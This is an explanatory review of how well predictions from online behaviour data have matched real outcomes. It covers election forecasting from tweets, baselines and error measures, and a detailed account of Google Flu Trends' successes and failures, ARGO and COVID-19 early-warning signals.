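# Predicting elections, protests, epidemics and public opinion from online behaviour: the record against real outcomes

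## What these predictions are and how they are tested

Since about 2008, researchers, companies and governments have tried to predict what large numbers of people will do, or are already doing, from online behaviour data, the records people leave when they search, post, like, follow and share. The outcomes range from election results and flu epidemics to protests, car sales and shifts in public opinion. Interest grew fast. In *Using Social Media to Predict the Future*, Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017) counted nearly 20,000 articles from 2015 alone that mention social media, data and prediction together. For their review they screened 958 abstracts and kept 106 studies. Most of the rest predicted nothing offline, gave no numerical results or had no real-world figures to check the predictions against.

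### The data and the recipe

Online data attracted researchers mainly because they were available quickly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes its flu figures about two weeks late, because staff must collect and clean doctors' reports. A search engine records a query for flu remedies immediately. Online data also cost little to collect. A polling company has to find a sample of voters and question them, while almost anyone could collect tweets, of which users posted more than 500 million on an average day in 2013. Much of the data also includes a location. Google Trends, Google's public index of how often people search for something, gives figures by country and, within the United States, by state and metropolitan area.

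The basic recipe has three steps. The forecaster collects a signal, fits it to past outcomes (that is, finds the weights that best turn the old signal into the old results) and then applies those weights to fresh data. Choi and Varian (2011), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, did this for the monthly sales of US car and parts dealers. They began with no online data at all:

sales this month = a + b₁ × (sales last month) + b₁₂ × (sales twelve months ago) + error

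The sales figures are all logarithms, so the errors can be read roughly as percentages. Choi and Varian then added two terms from Google Trends, the search volumes for trucks and SUVs and for car insurance in the first full week of the month. The Census Bureau releases its first sales figure two weeks after the month ends, so the searches give an estimate four to six weeks earlier. The crudest election forecasts fit no model and take a party's share of the posts as its share of the vote.

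Searches can predict sales without causing them. In Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik contrasts a policy maker who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether dances cause rain, with one who is deciding whether to take an umbrella and needs only an accurate forecast. Online behaviour data serve the second kind of decision. The data must still be connected to the outcome, usually through people who know something about it. Phillips and colleagues describe two attempts from football. One group of researchers used posts to work out when matches would take place, which fans already know, to within eight hours and up to six days ahead. Another tried to predict who would win at the 2014 World Cup, which fans don't know, and did no better than chance in the early matches.

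### Forecasts, nowcasts and retrospective studies

A forecast is made before the outcome happens. A nowcast estimates something happening now, before the official figure comes out. The car-sales model is a nowcast, and so was Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches. A retrospective study "predicts" an outcome that the researchers already knew when they built the model.

All three kinds of work are called prediction, but they show different things. A forecast published before a vote shows that the method and data were enough to produce that number in advance. One success may be luck, but a run of them is much better evidence. A nowcast fixed before the official figure comes out shows that the signal can stand in for the figure until it is published. It does not show that the signal gives advance notice of events. Choi and Varian claim only to predict the present, and leave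 open whether June's searches help predict July's sales. A retrospective study shows that signal and outcome were related in the past under at least one way of setting up the calculation. It does not show that anyone would have chosen that way without knowing the outcome.

Nearly all the early election work was retrospective. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) found that researchers had written up every published attempt after the vote. Gayo-Avello's other 2012 survey, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, argued that elections take place practically all the time, so anyone who claims to have a method should predict the next one. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015) predicted the 2015 British general election from tweets gathered at least a month before polling day.

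The kinds of prediction can also be hard to tell apart within a single study. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, give the example of predicting how far a post will spread. Some researchers use only information available before the post goes out. Others watch the first shares arrive and then predict the rest, which Hofman and colleagues call "peeking". Peeking generally gives much better results, but the task is easier.

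### Fit, accuracy and error

In-sample fit is how closely a model matches the data used to build it, as when researchers derive a formula from ten past elections and score it on the same ten. Out-of-sample accuracy is how closely a model matches data that played no part in building it, as when they score that formula on the eleventh election. Ideally, this data comes from after the researchers fixed the model.

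A model's fit to past data can improve while its out-of-sample predictions get worse. Choi and Varian also modelled weekly claims for unemployment benefit in the United States, at first using only the previous week's claims. Adding searches about jobs and about welfare raised R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, from 0.961 to 0.962. An extra variable never lowers R² on the data used for fitting, because a standard regression can give a useless variable a weight of zero. In the out-of-sample test, which predicted each week from earlier data plus that week's searches, adding the searches raised the average error over the whole period from 3.37% to 3.68%. They did reduce the error during the recession of 2007 to 2009, from 3.98% to 3.44%.

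For car sales, R² rose from 0.72 to 0.82 and the out-of-sample error fell from 6.34% to 5.66%. Even this test is not perfectly clean, because Choi and Varian chose the two search categories by trying them on the whole series, including the months they later used for testing.

Results like these are why Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, tells forecasters not to use R², and not to choose the most accurate model by in-sample fit. The danger is overfitting, in which a model captures accidents of its data along with the lasting pattern. Someone who compares a million search terms with five past flu seasons will find some that rose and fell with flu by coincidence, and those terms won't help predict the sixth. Choi and Varian may have run into this when their automatic procedure for choosing variables picked searches about crime and justice as a predictor of Australian consumer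 confidence. They could not explain the link or know whether it would last.

Researchers can also overfit by testing many models on the same held-back data and reporting the best one. Hofman and colleagues recommend splitting the data into a training set to fit the models, a validation set to choose among them, and a test set to use only once, for the final score. That works when data are abundant, but a country that votes every four years and has had social media for two or three elections does not have enough outcomes to split.

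Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a forecast's misses, ignoring direction. For elections the unit is percentage points of vote share. If a forecaster gives three parties 40, 35 and 25 percent and they win 43, 33 and 24, the misses are 3, 2 and 1 points and the MAE is 2. A forecast with a smaller MAE is not always the one that gets the winner right. Gayo-Avello cites tweet-based estimates for two US Senate races in 2010. The Kentucky estimate had an MAE of 39.6 points but put the winner ahead, while the California estimate had an MAE of 6.3 points and put the loser ahead.

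Vote shares are quantities, but protests and outbreaks either happen or don't, so forecasts of them are usually measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of warnings that matched an event, and recall is the share of events that had a warning. Plain accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, is misleading for rare events because a forecaster can score well by never warning anyone. Armstrong uses the example of the tornado forecasts made in 1884 by J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant. Finley warned of a tornado 25 times and was right 11 times, a precision of 44%. There were 14 tornadoes, so his recall was 11 out of 14, or 79%. Including his forecasts of no tornado, he was right in 98.2% of 934 forecasts, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.5% and missed every tornado.

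### Baselines, and why 85 out of 100 can be a failure

A baseline is a simple prediction that a model must beat to be useful, such as last week's value, re-election of the incumbent or a polling average. Baselines are often hard to beat. Armstrong reports a test on 98 annual series of product sales in which assuming no change did as well as any of five other extrapolation methods.

Suppose a legislature has 100 seats, an incumbent is defending each one, and 90 of them win. A model built on tweets that calls 85 races correctly does better than a coin flip, which would get about 50 right. But it does worse than predicting that every incumbent will win, which would get 90 right without using any tweets.

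| | Incumbent won | Incumbent lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model called the incumbent | 82 | 7 | 89 |
| Model called the challenger | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The model disagreed with the simple rule in 11 races. It was right in 3 of them and wrong in 8, so using the tweets reduced the number of correct predictions from 90 to 85. Its precision in predicting upsets was 27% (3 of 11) and its recall was 30% (3 of 10).

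A study of this model could nonetheless report a very high correlation with vote share. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and 1 is a perfect score. Suppose the legislature has two parties, A and B, and the model overestimates party A's vote by exactly five points in every district. The estimates correlate perfectly with the results, because correlation ignores a constant error, but they give the wrong winner wherever party A took between 45 and 50 percent. If there are 15 such districts, they account for all 15 of the model's mistakes. A high correlation also comes mostly from the safe seats, where party A takes 25 or 75 percent and the winner is clear without a forecast.

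Real correlations can be high simply because the last election's results predict the next one's. Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, modelled the vote in US House districts from each district's previous result and got an R² of 0.70, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.84. Adding the candidates' shares of tweets raised R² to 0.71, while tweets alone gave 0.16. The invented scores are also realistic. In districts that Democrats held before the 2012 election, Huberty's forecasts from the language of tweets predicted 85% of the winners, against 90% for the incumbency rule.

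Predicting that the incumbent will win is a demanding baseline in the United States. According to *How (Not) To Predict Elections* (Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, 2011), incumbents won 91.6% of the congressional races they contested in 2008 and 84.5% even in 2010, a bad year for them. This baseline can't be used for open seats, or in countries where voters choose among party lists. For vote shares, Gayo-Avello proposes using the previous election's result instead. In Singapore in 2011, counting tweets did worse than that baseline, with a mean absolute error of 5.23 points against 3.36.

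A model that predicts worse than the baseline can still contain information the baseline lacks. Combining the two shows whether it does. In New Zealand's 2011 election, according to Phillips and colleagues, the number of Facebook friends predicted the winner in 16.7% of races. A baseline of incumbency and similar facts predicted the winner in 88.1%, and the two together in 90.5%. The Facebook data therefore added 2.4 percentage points, and crediting it with the full 90.5% would be badly misleading.

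### Three questions for any prediction

Did the forecasters fix the prediction before the outcome? What did they score it against? Did it beat a baseline?

Metaxas and colleagues say forecasters should set down four things before an election: how and on which dates they will collect the data, how they will clean it (including the choice of keywords), which algorithm they will run and with what settings, and how they will interpret the output. Someone who knows the result can bias the prediction through any of these choices, often without meaning to. Hofman and colleagues want researchers who claim to have confirmed a finding to register such choices publicly, along with their predictions.

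The second question is which reference record (the official or independently compiled figures) the predictions are scored against. Gayo-Avello found election studies that compared their predictions with polls, with the popular vote and with shares of seats, and advised using the actual result instead of polls. Matching the polls shows only that a model can imitate them, and the model will share their mistakes. The choice of accuracy measure matters as much as the choice of record. Hofman and colleagues used one set of Twitter data and one model of how posts spread to show that a researcher could call the predictions "extremely accurate" or report that 60% of the variation remained unexplained, depending on the measure and on which posts they counted.

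When a model beats a baseline, the size of the margin matters, and so does the number of outcomes behind it. In the invented legislature, a model that called 92 races correctly would beat the incumbency rule by two. It could do that by picking the challenger in only four districts and being right in three, which is weak evidence that it would beat the rule again at the next election.

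## Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

Google Flu Trends had an unusually fair and public test because Google published each week's estimate of flu in the United States before the CDC released its own figure. Outsiders could then check the estimate against the CDC's figure, and use the CDC's figures from earlier weeks as a baseline. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, launched the service in November 2008 and later extended it to 29 countries. According to *Algorithmic futures* (Duclos, 2019), Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said a year after the launch that many people believed it could save 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 lives a year.

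### How the model worked

The CDC collects weekly reports from a national network of doctors and clinics and calculates the percentage of all visits that were for flu-like illness, which means a fever above 100°F with a cough or sore throat. This includes people with other infections that cause the same symptoms. Google tried to estimate this percentage, not the number of people infected with flu.

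Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), a team from Google and the CDC, described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They counted how often people in each state typed each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States, week by week, from 2003 to 2008. They counted every exact wording separately, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were different terms. They divided each count by the total number of searches in that place and week, because Google's overall traffic was growing.

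The team next looked for search terms that rose and fell with flu. They used 128 weeks of CDC data, from September 2003 to March 2007, for each of nine regions. For every term and region they fitted a model to 96 of the weeks and measured how well its estimates correlated with the CDC's figures for the other 32. They did this four times, holding back a different 32 weeks each time, then averaged each term's 36 correlations into one score. By their count this took 450 million fitted models. The team did not tell the computer which terms were related to illness, and reasoned that top terms unrelated to flu would have been a sign that the method was invalid.

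The team then added up different numbers of top-scoring terms and best matched the held-back data with the top 45. All 45 concerned flu or a related illness, including 11 about complications of flu and 8 about cold and flu remedies. Among the next 55 terms, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball, which Americans play in the flu season. Accuracy fell steeply when the team added the 81st term, "oscar nominations".

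The last step was a single regression with one explanatory variable:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that used any of the 45 terms, and ε is the error. The logit, or log-odds, of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is about −3.9 for 2%. Using log-odds keeps the estimates between 0 and 100%. When the percentages are small, it also means that a given proportional rise in searches raises the estimate by a fixed proportion, whatever made people search. The team fitted β₀ and β₁ to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in each of nine regions.

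The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures across the nine regions. The team then tested the model on 42 further weeks in each region, from March 2007 to May 2008, that it had not used in any earlier step. The average correlation was 0.97, and the lowest for any region was 0.92. Against Utah's own state figures, the correlation was 0.90. Google could produce an estimate about a day after the week ended, one to two weeks ahead of the CDC's reports.

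This was a proper but narrow out-of-sample test. The 42 weeks covered one ordinary flu season, and the 1,152 points came from only four seasons. The team scored the model by correlation, which can hide a constant error, and their article does not compare it with a baseline such as the CDC's latest available figure. They warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search for flu terms and push the estimates too high.

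### The 2009 pandemic

Google Flu Trends made its first big error in 2009, when it underestimated swine flu, a new strain of H1N1 that began to spread in the United States in April, well outside the usual flu season. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) added up how far the weekly figures rose above the normal level for the time of year. Over the spring wave, the total was 10.3 percentage points for the CDC's national figures and 0.3 for Google's. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

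Much of this did not show up in the correlation. Google's estimates for New York still had an R² of 0.78 with the city's figures, but when the city's figure was ten points higher, Google's tended to be only about half a point higher.

Staff at Google and the CDC investigated what had gone wrong. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reported a national correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave, excluding two weeks around the start of May because of the "tremendous media attention" to the outbreak. Over the whole pandemic (March to December 2009), Google's estimates were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points, more than five times the average error in the six earlier seasons.

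The choice of search terms explains much of the shortfall. Searches about flu complications, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from the earlier relationship between searches and doctor visits, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures closely. Cook and colleagues also suggested that people who fall ill in summer may use different words from those who fall ill in winter.

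In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 search terms, only 11 of them from the old list. Searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% of the model's search volume to 69%. Google trained the new model on data that included the spring wave, so its correlation of 0.95 for that wave measures only in-sample fit. The correlation was 0.985 for the autumn wave, which was not in the training data. But by Olson and colleagues' measure, the new model captured only about three quarters of the excess illness that autumn.

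Olson and colleagues also compared how well each model performed in the period Google used to build it and in later use. Nationally, R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the original model and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the new one, which they followed until March 2013.

### Estimates more than double the CDC's

Cook and colleagues had written of updating the model every year, but Google kept the 2009 model for almost four years because it seemed to be working, as its engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues later explained in *Google Disease Trends* (2013). From the launch until the 2012–13 season, the average error was 0.30 percentage points and the largest was 1.13. In the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

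The engineers later tested other models on the worst weeks. One used the existing method, retrained on data from 2003 to 2012. Another, an elastic net, gave each search term its own weight and dropped the less useful terms.

| Week beginning | CDC | Google's live estimate | Same method, retrained | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
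| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Fresh data alone would have removed about two fifths of the error in the worst week. The elastic net did much better, but the engineers chose it after seeing that season's errors.

Copeland and colleagues wrote that they cared most about when a season started and peaked, and less about its size. Google's estimates did badly on timing too. Olson and colleagues calculated that in 2012–13 the estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the CDC's figures did and peaked three weeks after them. The estimates had also crossed the threshold eight weeks early in 2011–12.

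Google's estimates were already too high before the season that made the news. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Google's estimate was higher than the CDC's figure in 100 of 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013.

### Old CDC data did better

The same researchers had published the most damaging comparison in *Science* in March 2014. They compared Google's live estimates with a forecast based only on CDC figures that were already a few weeks old and an adjustment for the time of year. In the out-of-sample period, Google's mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points and the CDC-only forecast's was 0.311. CDC data three weeks old also estimated the current level of flu more accurately than Google did.

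But combining the two sources worked better than either alone, with an MAE of 0.232. In their follow-up paper the researchers give the combined model in full. In words it is:

flu now = a + b₁ × (Google's estimate now) + b₂ × (CDC figure two weeks ago) + b₃ × (Google's error two weeks ago) + b₄ × (Google's error three weeks ago) + an adjustment for the week of the year

The two error terms matter because Google's errors persisted for weeks. If the estimate was three points too high two weeks earlier, it was probably still too high, so a forecaster could subtract part of the old error from the new estimate. According to *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), Google's engineers used CDC data to train the model but not to adjust its estimates during the season.

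An even simpler baseline was also more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, predicted that each week's percentage would equal the previous week's. From March 2007 to August 2015 this rule had an MAE of 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google. Google's MAE was still 0.38 for the period after the 2009 revision, so the revision did not make the estimates more accurate overall. The rule was only slightly slower than Google, because the CDC released each week's figure on the following Friday, near the end of the week to be predicted.

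Katsikopoulos and colleagues credited the rule's simplicity. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle agreed that forecasters should routinely test complex models against simple rules, but doubted that simplicity explained the result and suggested adaptability instead. One of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' tests favours Castle's view. Predicting the same figure as in the same week a year earlier is just as simple, but this method's MAE was 0.73, almost twice Google's. A forecast from last week's figure catches up with a new outbreak within a week or so, while a forecast from last year's can miss it entirely.

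### Why the estimates were too high

Copeland and colleagues at Google blamed the news, proposing that heavy coverage of the 2012–13 season led worried people to search for flu terms. They had expected some of this and built in "spike detectors" to remove sudden surges, which typically lasted three to seven days, but the surge that winter lasted the whole season. The model's design made it more vulnerable because it added together the searches for all its terms, so terms that people searched for more often counted more, however well or badly they tracked flu.

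The timing in the table fits Google's account. The CDC's figure fell after the week of 23 December, while Google's estimate climbed for three more weeks. In mid-January New York State declared a public health emergency. Duclos adds that news stories reported Google's record estimates, which may have prompted more searches and raised the estimates further.

Lazer and colleagues were not persuaded that news coverage explained the errors. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was already about 65% above the CDC's figure. Few people noticed because there was little flu that week, so the raw error was only about a fifth as large as it would be a year later. The chart Google had published to show that errors followed news coverage supposedly covered 2004 to 2013, but its news data seemed to begin only in 2010. It therefore left out the coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and of swine flu in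 2009. The critics thought both panics were probably at least as big as the one in 2012–13, and the 2009 model had performed fairly well during them.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Google trained the 2009 model on data that included the bird flu winter and the first wave of swine flu. A good match in those months therefore partly reflects the model's training. Only the autumn wave of 2009 tested the model on a flu scare it had not been trained on. The overestimates of 2011–12 are a better argument against the media explanation, because they came a year before the coverage that Google blamed.

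The critics mainly suspected changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google announced that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who typed a general question about flu might then click on a suggested search about treatment, adding to the count without being any sicker. The critics found that searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the errors in Google's estimates. The long run of high estimates also began soon after the first of these changes.

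The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Google never published its list of terms, so the critics relied on Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose frequency matched a given series of figures over time. The tool worked only with national data, and it returned none of the example terms Google had mentioned in its papers. Google also announced 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so a change that roughly coincides with an error is easy to find.

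A third possibility is overfitting, with some of the search terms tracking winter rather than flu. The risk was high because there were 50 million candidate terms and only four flu seasons to match. The critics saw the basketball searches as a warning sign and said Google's engineers had removed such terms by hand. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that the cutoff at 45 terms excluded them automatically, but the risk of overfitting is the same either way. This explanation fits well with the failure in spring 2009, when flu spread outside winter.

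There is also some evidence that searches about other illnesses contributed to the overestimates of 2011–12. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015), Lampos, Miller and colleagues, who included members of Google's Flu Trends team and had access to the real search logs, rebuilt the original type of model. They examined 21 weeks from December 2011 to April 2012, when its estimates were far too high. On average, 24.5% of the signal came from the term "rsv", which stands for respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection that also spreads in winter. "Flu symptoms" accounted for 17.5%, and the other terms in the top five included a cough medicine and "symptoms of pneumonia".

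The rebuilt model differed from the one Google ran, however. Lampos and colleagues retrained it before each season, and its average error was 9.5% of the CDC's figure in 2012–13, the season when Google's live estimates were at their worst. The rebuilt model is therefore better evidence of how this kind of model can go wrong than of exactly what happened on Google's website.

The explanations are compatible. The use of search terms tied to winter and to complications of flu best explains the error in 2009. Searches about other infections probably contributed to the errors in 2011–12, and news coverage probably contributed to those in January 2013. Changes to the search engine plausibly had an effect, but nobody has demonstrated it. Outsiders couldn't determine the causes without the list of search terms. Google had a reason to keep the list secret, because searches for one of the terms increased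 at once when the *New York Times* printed it in 2008.

### Revision and closure

Google revised the model before the 2013–14 season. Copeland and colleagues announced a switch to the elastic net and a correction that reduced the influence of searches during heavy news coverage. Stefansen, an engineer on the project, later described the 2013 model as retrained but still using the original method, which seems to conflict with that announcement.

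The new estimates were better but still tended to be too high. Lazer and colleagues found that they exceeded the CDC's figure in 23 of the first 31 weeks, and that the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Google's MAE was 0.211 points, slightly lower than the 0.233 of a model using only older CDC figures and the time of year, but with about thirty weeks of data the difference could easily have been chance. Adding the CDC's figures and Google's own past errors to the search estimates reduced the MAE to 0.085. Across the ten regions, this combined model beat the others by more than chance would explain.

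The critics also had trouble checking Google's published data. For 6 October 2013, the main download page listed an estimate of 1.405%, close to the CDC's 1.274%, but a file of past estimates, supposedly from the same model, listed 0.328%. Another file was labelled as the 2009 model's results but contained the 2008 model's. Lazer and colleagues tried to ask Google about the discrepancies but couldn't reach anyone.

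For the 2014–15 season, Google finally did what its critics had recommended and introduced a model that, according to Stefansen, would take in CDC data as the season went on. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) uses Flu Trends as an example of a model never refitted after 2009, but Google revised it in 2013 and 2014. The 2014 revision had little visible effect, as the model's errors were similar to those of earlier seasons, apart from the disastrous 2012–13 season.

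Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates on 20 August 2015. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), the team wrote that it would instead supply search data to researchers at Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and the CDC. It did not cite accuracy as a reason for the change.

### The 2019 reappraisal

In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, the Columbia researchers Kandula and Shaman (2019) argued that critics had judged Flu Trends too harshly. They pointed out that the CDC's first figure for a week is provisional. Some doctors report late, so the CDC keeps revising the figure for weeks and occasionally months. Most earlier studies had used the final figures throughout, including as the "old CDC data" in the baselines, although a health official in the middle of a season would have had only the provisional ones.

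Kandula and Shaman therefore compared both Google's estimates and the CDC's first figures with the CDC's final figures. They used mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which penalises large misses heavily. With 2012–13 left out, the error was 0.364 for Google and 0.143 for the CDC's first figures. Google's error was still about two and a half times as large, although its estimate for each week was available nearly a week earlier.

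They then corrected Google's estimates with a statistical model that used the CDC's and Google's figures from the previous three weeks. For comparison, they forecast each week from earlier CDC data alone. The table gives the mean squared errors by season.

| Season | Google's live estimate | Google's estimate, corrected | Forecast from CDC data alone | CDC's first figure, about a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
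| 2010–11 | 0.546 | 0.214 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| 2011–12 | 0.355 | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.158 |
| 2012–13 | 5.753 | 0.617 | 0.431 | 0.175 |
| 2013–14 | 0.290 | 0.221 | 0.273 | 0.083 |
| 2014–15 | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.420 | 0.119 |

The correction removed 89% of the error in 2012–13, which supports Kandula and Shaman's claim that Google could have avoided its worst failure. In the other four seasons, the corrected estimates were more accurate than the forecast from CDC data alone, so the search data added information. In 2012–13, the forecast from CDC data alone was more accurate. Kandula and Shaman also conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures, but in their results this was true in only one of the five seasons.

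The search data also improved forecasts. When Kandula and Shaman added the corrected estimates to a model that predicted flu one to four weeks ahead, its mean squared error fell from 0.761 to 0.605. The error fell at every lead time, in every season and in all but two regions. Much of the gain probably came from having one more week of data to start from.

These results support using Flu Trends as a supplement to CDC data, which is how Ginsberg and colleagues presented it in 2009. On their own, the estimates Google published were still less accurate than the CDC's figure for the previous week. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with the CDC's first figures, for the weeks where these were available, the previous week's figure had an MAE of 0.27 points, against 0.42 for Google's estimates.

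Critics and defenders largely agree on the value of combining search data with past flu levels. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a similar test, in which adding Flu Trends to a model based on past flu levels cut the out-of-sample mean absolute error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used. Later search-based models were designed to combine the two, including ARGO, which *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) describes as an improvement on Google's model.

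## Search data in flu and COVID-19 forecasting after Google Flu Trends

The models that followed Google Flu Trends generally used search data to supplement official figures, not replace them. The best known for flu is ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data). An autoregression predicts a series of figures from its own past values.

### ARGO

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, tried to fix three faults in Google's original model. The model was not updated with new CDC figures during the season, it combined all its search terms into one number, and it did not use past flu levels.

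ARGO estimates the same quantity as Google did, the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a single regression:

flu this week = μ + α₁ × (flu 1 week ago) + … + α₅₂ × (flu 52 weeks ago) + β₁ × (searches for term 1 this week) + … + β₁₀₀ × (searches for term 100 this week) + ε

Here μ is a constant and ε is the error. The flu figures are converted to log-odds, as in Google's model, and the search volumes to logarithms. Using a full year of past flu figures lets the model capture the seasonal pattern as well as the recent trend.

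Yang and colleagues fitted this regression to only the latest 104 weeks of data. It has 153 unknown numbers, so an ordinary regression would find endless sets of weights that all match the past perfectly. They therefore chose the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors over the 104 weeks) + λ × (sum of the sizes of all 152 weights, ignoring sign)

The second part is a penalty on nonzero weights. A past flu figure or search term keeps a weight only if it reduces the errors by more than the penalty it adds. The number λ sets how strict the penalty is, and the researchers chose it by testing different values on held-back data. On average, 14 of the 100 search terms had a nonzero weight each week. The first list of candidate terms included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", and ARGO often gave such terms zero weight.

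Each week, ARGO drops the oldest week from its data window, adds the newest and estimates every weight again, which lets it adapt. In the week ending 2 May 2009, at the start of the swine flu outbreak, its estimate was too low because past figures pointed to a normal spring. The next week's fit moved some of the weight from past figures to searches. The opposite problem came in the winter of 2012–13, when searches rose far above the level of illness. ARGO missed the peak by one week and Google Flu Trends by about four.

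Yang and colleagues tested the model retrospectively on the period from March 2009 to July 2015. For each week, they used CDC figures only up to the week before, and they chose the search terms with data from before the weeks to be estimated. The table shows each method's MAE divided by that of a baseline that uses the previous week's CDC figure as its estimate, so a ratio below 1 means the method had a smaller average error than the baseline.

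| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Past three weeks of CDC data plus Google's estimate | Past three weeks of CDC data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.65 | 1.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 2010–11 | 0.57 | 1.26 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 2011–12 | 0.75 | 3.28 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| 2012–13 | 0.65 | 5.03 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 2013–14 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
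| 2014–15 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Over the whole period, the baseline's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with about 0.13 for ARGO, about 0.19 for the model using only past CDC figures and about 0.37 for Google's estimates. ARGO beat the baseline in every season. Google's results for the pandemic may overstate its accuracy, because the estimates may come from a model that Google had trained on some of those months.

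The fourth column shows that adding a search estimate to official data does not always help. Google's finished estimate improved the three-week model during the pandemic and in two of the five ordinary seasons, but made it worse in the other three. Yang and colleagues argue that a model needs the individual search terms, because many terms add nothing beyond the recent flu figures, and a model given only a single combined number cannot drop them.

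Some of ARGO's advantage may come from its longer flu history, since it used a year of past figures while the model that relied only on past figures used three weeks. The cleanest comparison would be with a version of ARGO without the search terms, but the rival methods did not include one. The search data clearly had some effect, though. Week-to-week changes in ARGO's estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with changes in the CDC's figures, against 0.39 for the three-week model, whose estimates tend to show a sudden rise a week late.

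### Early warnings of COVID-19

ARGO needs years of official figures, and in early 2020 there were none for COVID-19. Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2021), in *An early warning approach to monitor COVID-19 activity with multiple digital traces*, therefore first examined whether online activity in each US state began to grow before confirmed cases and deaths did.

They used six sources:

- Google searches, mainly for "fever", "covid" and "quarantine"
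- tweets containing words related to the epidemic
- doctors' searches on UpToDate, a medical reference service
- fever readings from Kinsa thermometers, which send data through a phone
- phone data on how much people were travelling
- infections estimated by GLEAM, a computer simulation of how epidemics spread

Only the first three are online behaviour data in the ordinary sense. For every source and every day, the researchers fitted a curve for exponential growth to the latest 14 days:

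y(t) = β × e^(γ(t − t₀)) + ε

The researchers recorded an upturn when the estimated probability that the growth rate, γ, was zero or less fell below 5%. They did the same for confirmed cases, deaths and "excess" flu-like illness, meaning doctor visits beyond what a normal flu season would produce. They also combined the probabilities from the separate sources into one indicator, leaving out travel when looking for upturns.

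In the first period, from March to May 2020, tweets rose first in 35 states and Google searches rose first in 7. Both grew two to three weeks before confirmed cases and three to four weeks before deaths. The combined indicator rose a median of 19.5 days before cases and 29 days before deaths. Kogan and colleagues say in one place that the combined indicator rose two to three weeks before flu-like illness, but in another that the two were simultaneous. If they were simultaneous, the indicator gave little warning that doctors' reports could not have given.

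It is also hard to interpret online activity that rose before confirmed cases did in March 2020. Tests were scarce, so confirmed cases partly measured how quickly states could test people. Americans were reading about the virus before it reached them, and the keywords for tweets included "panic buying" and "state of emergency", which people would use whether or not anyone nearby was ill. In the first version of the paper, from July 2020, Kogan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Twitter and Google activity represented illness or the intensity of news coverage.

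Some evidence suggests that searches for "fever" reflected illness. They began to grow within three days of the fevers that thermometers recorded and about 21 days before deaths did, which fits earlier estimates of 20 days from first symptoms to death. This evidence covers only that search term, not the tweets, which usually gave the earliest signal.

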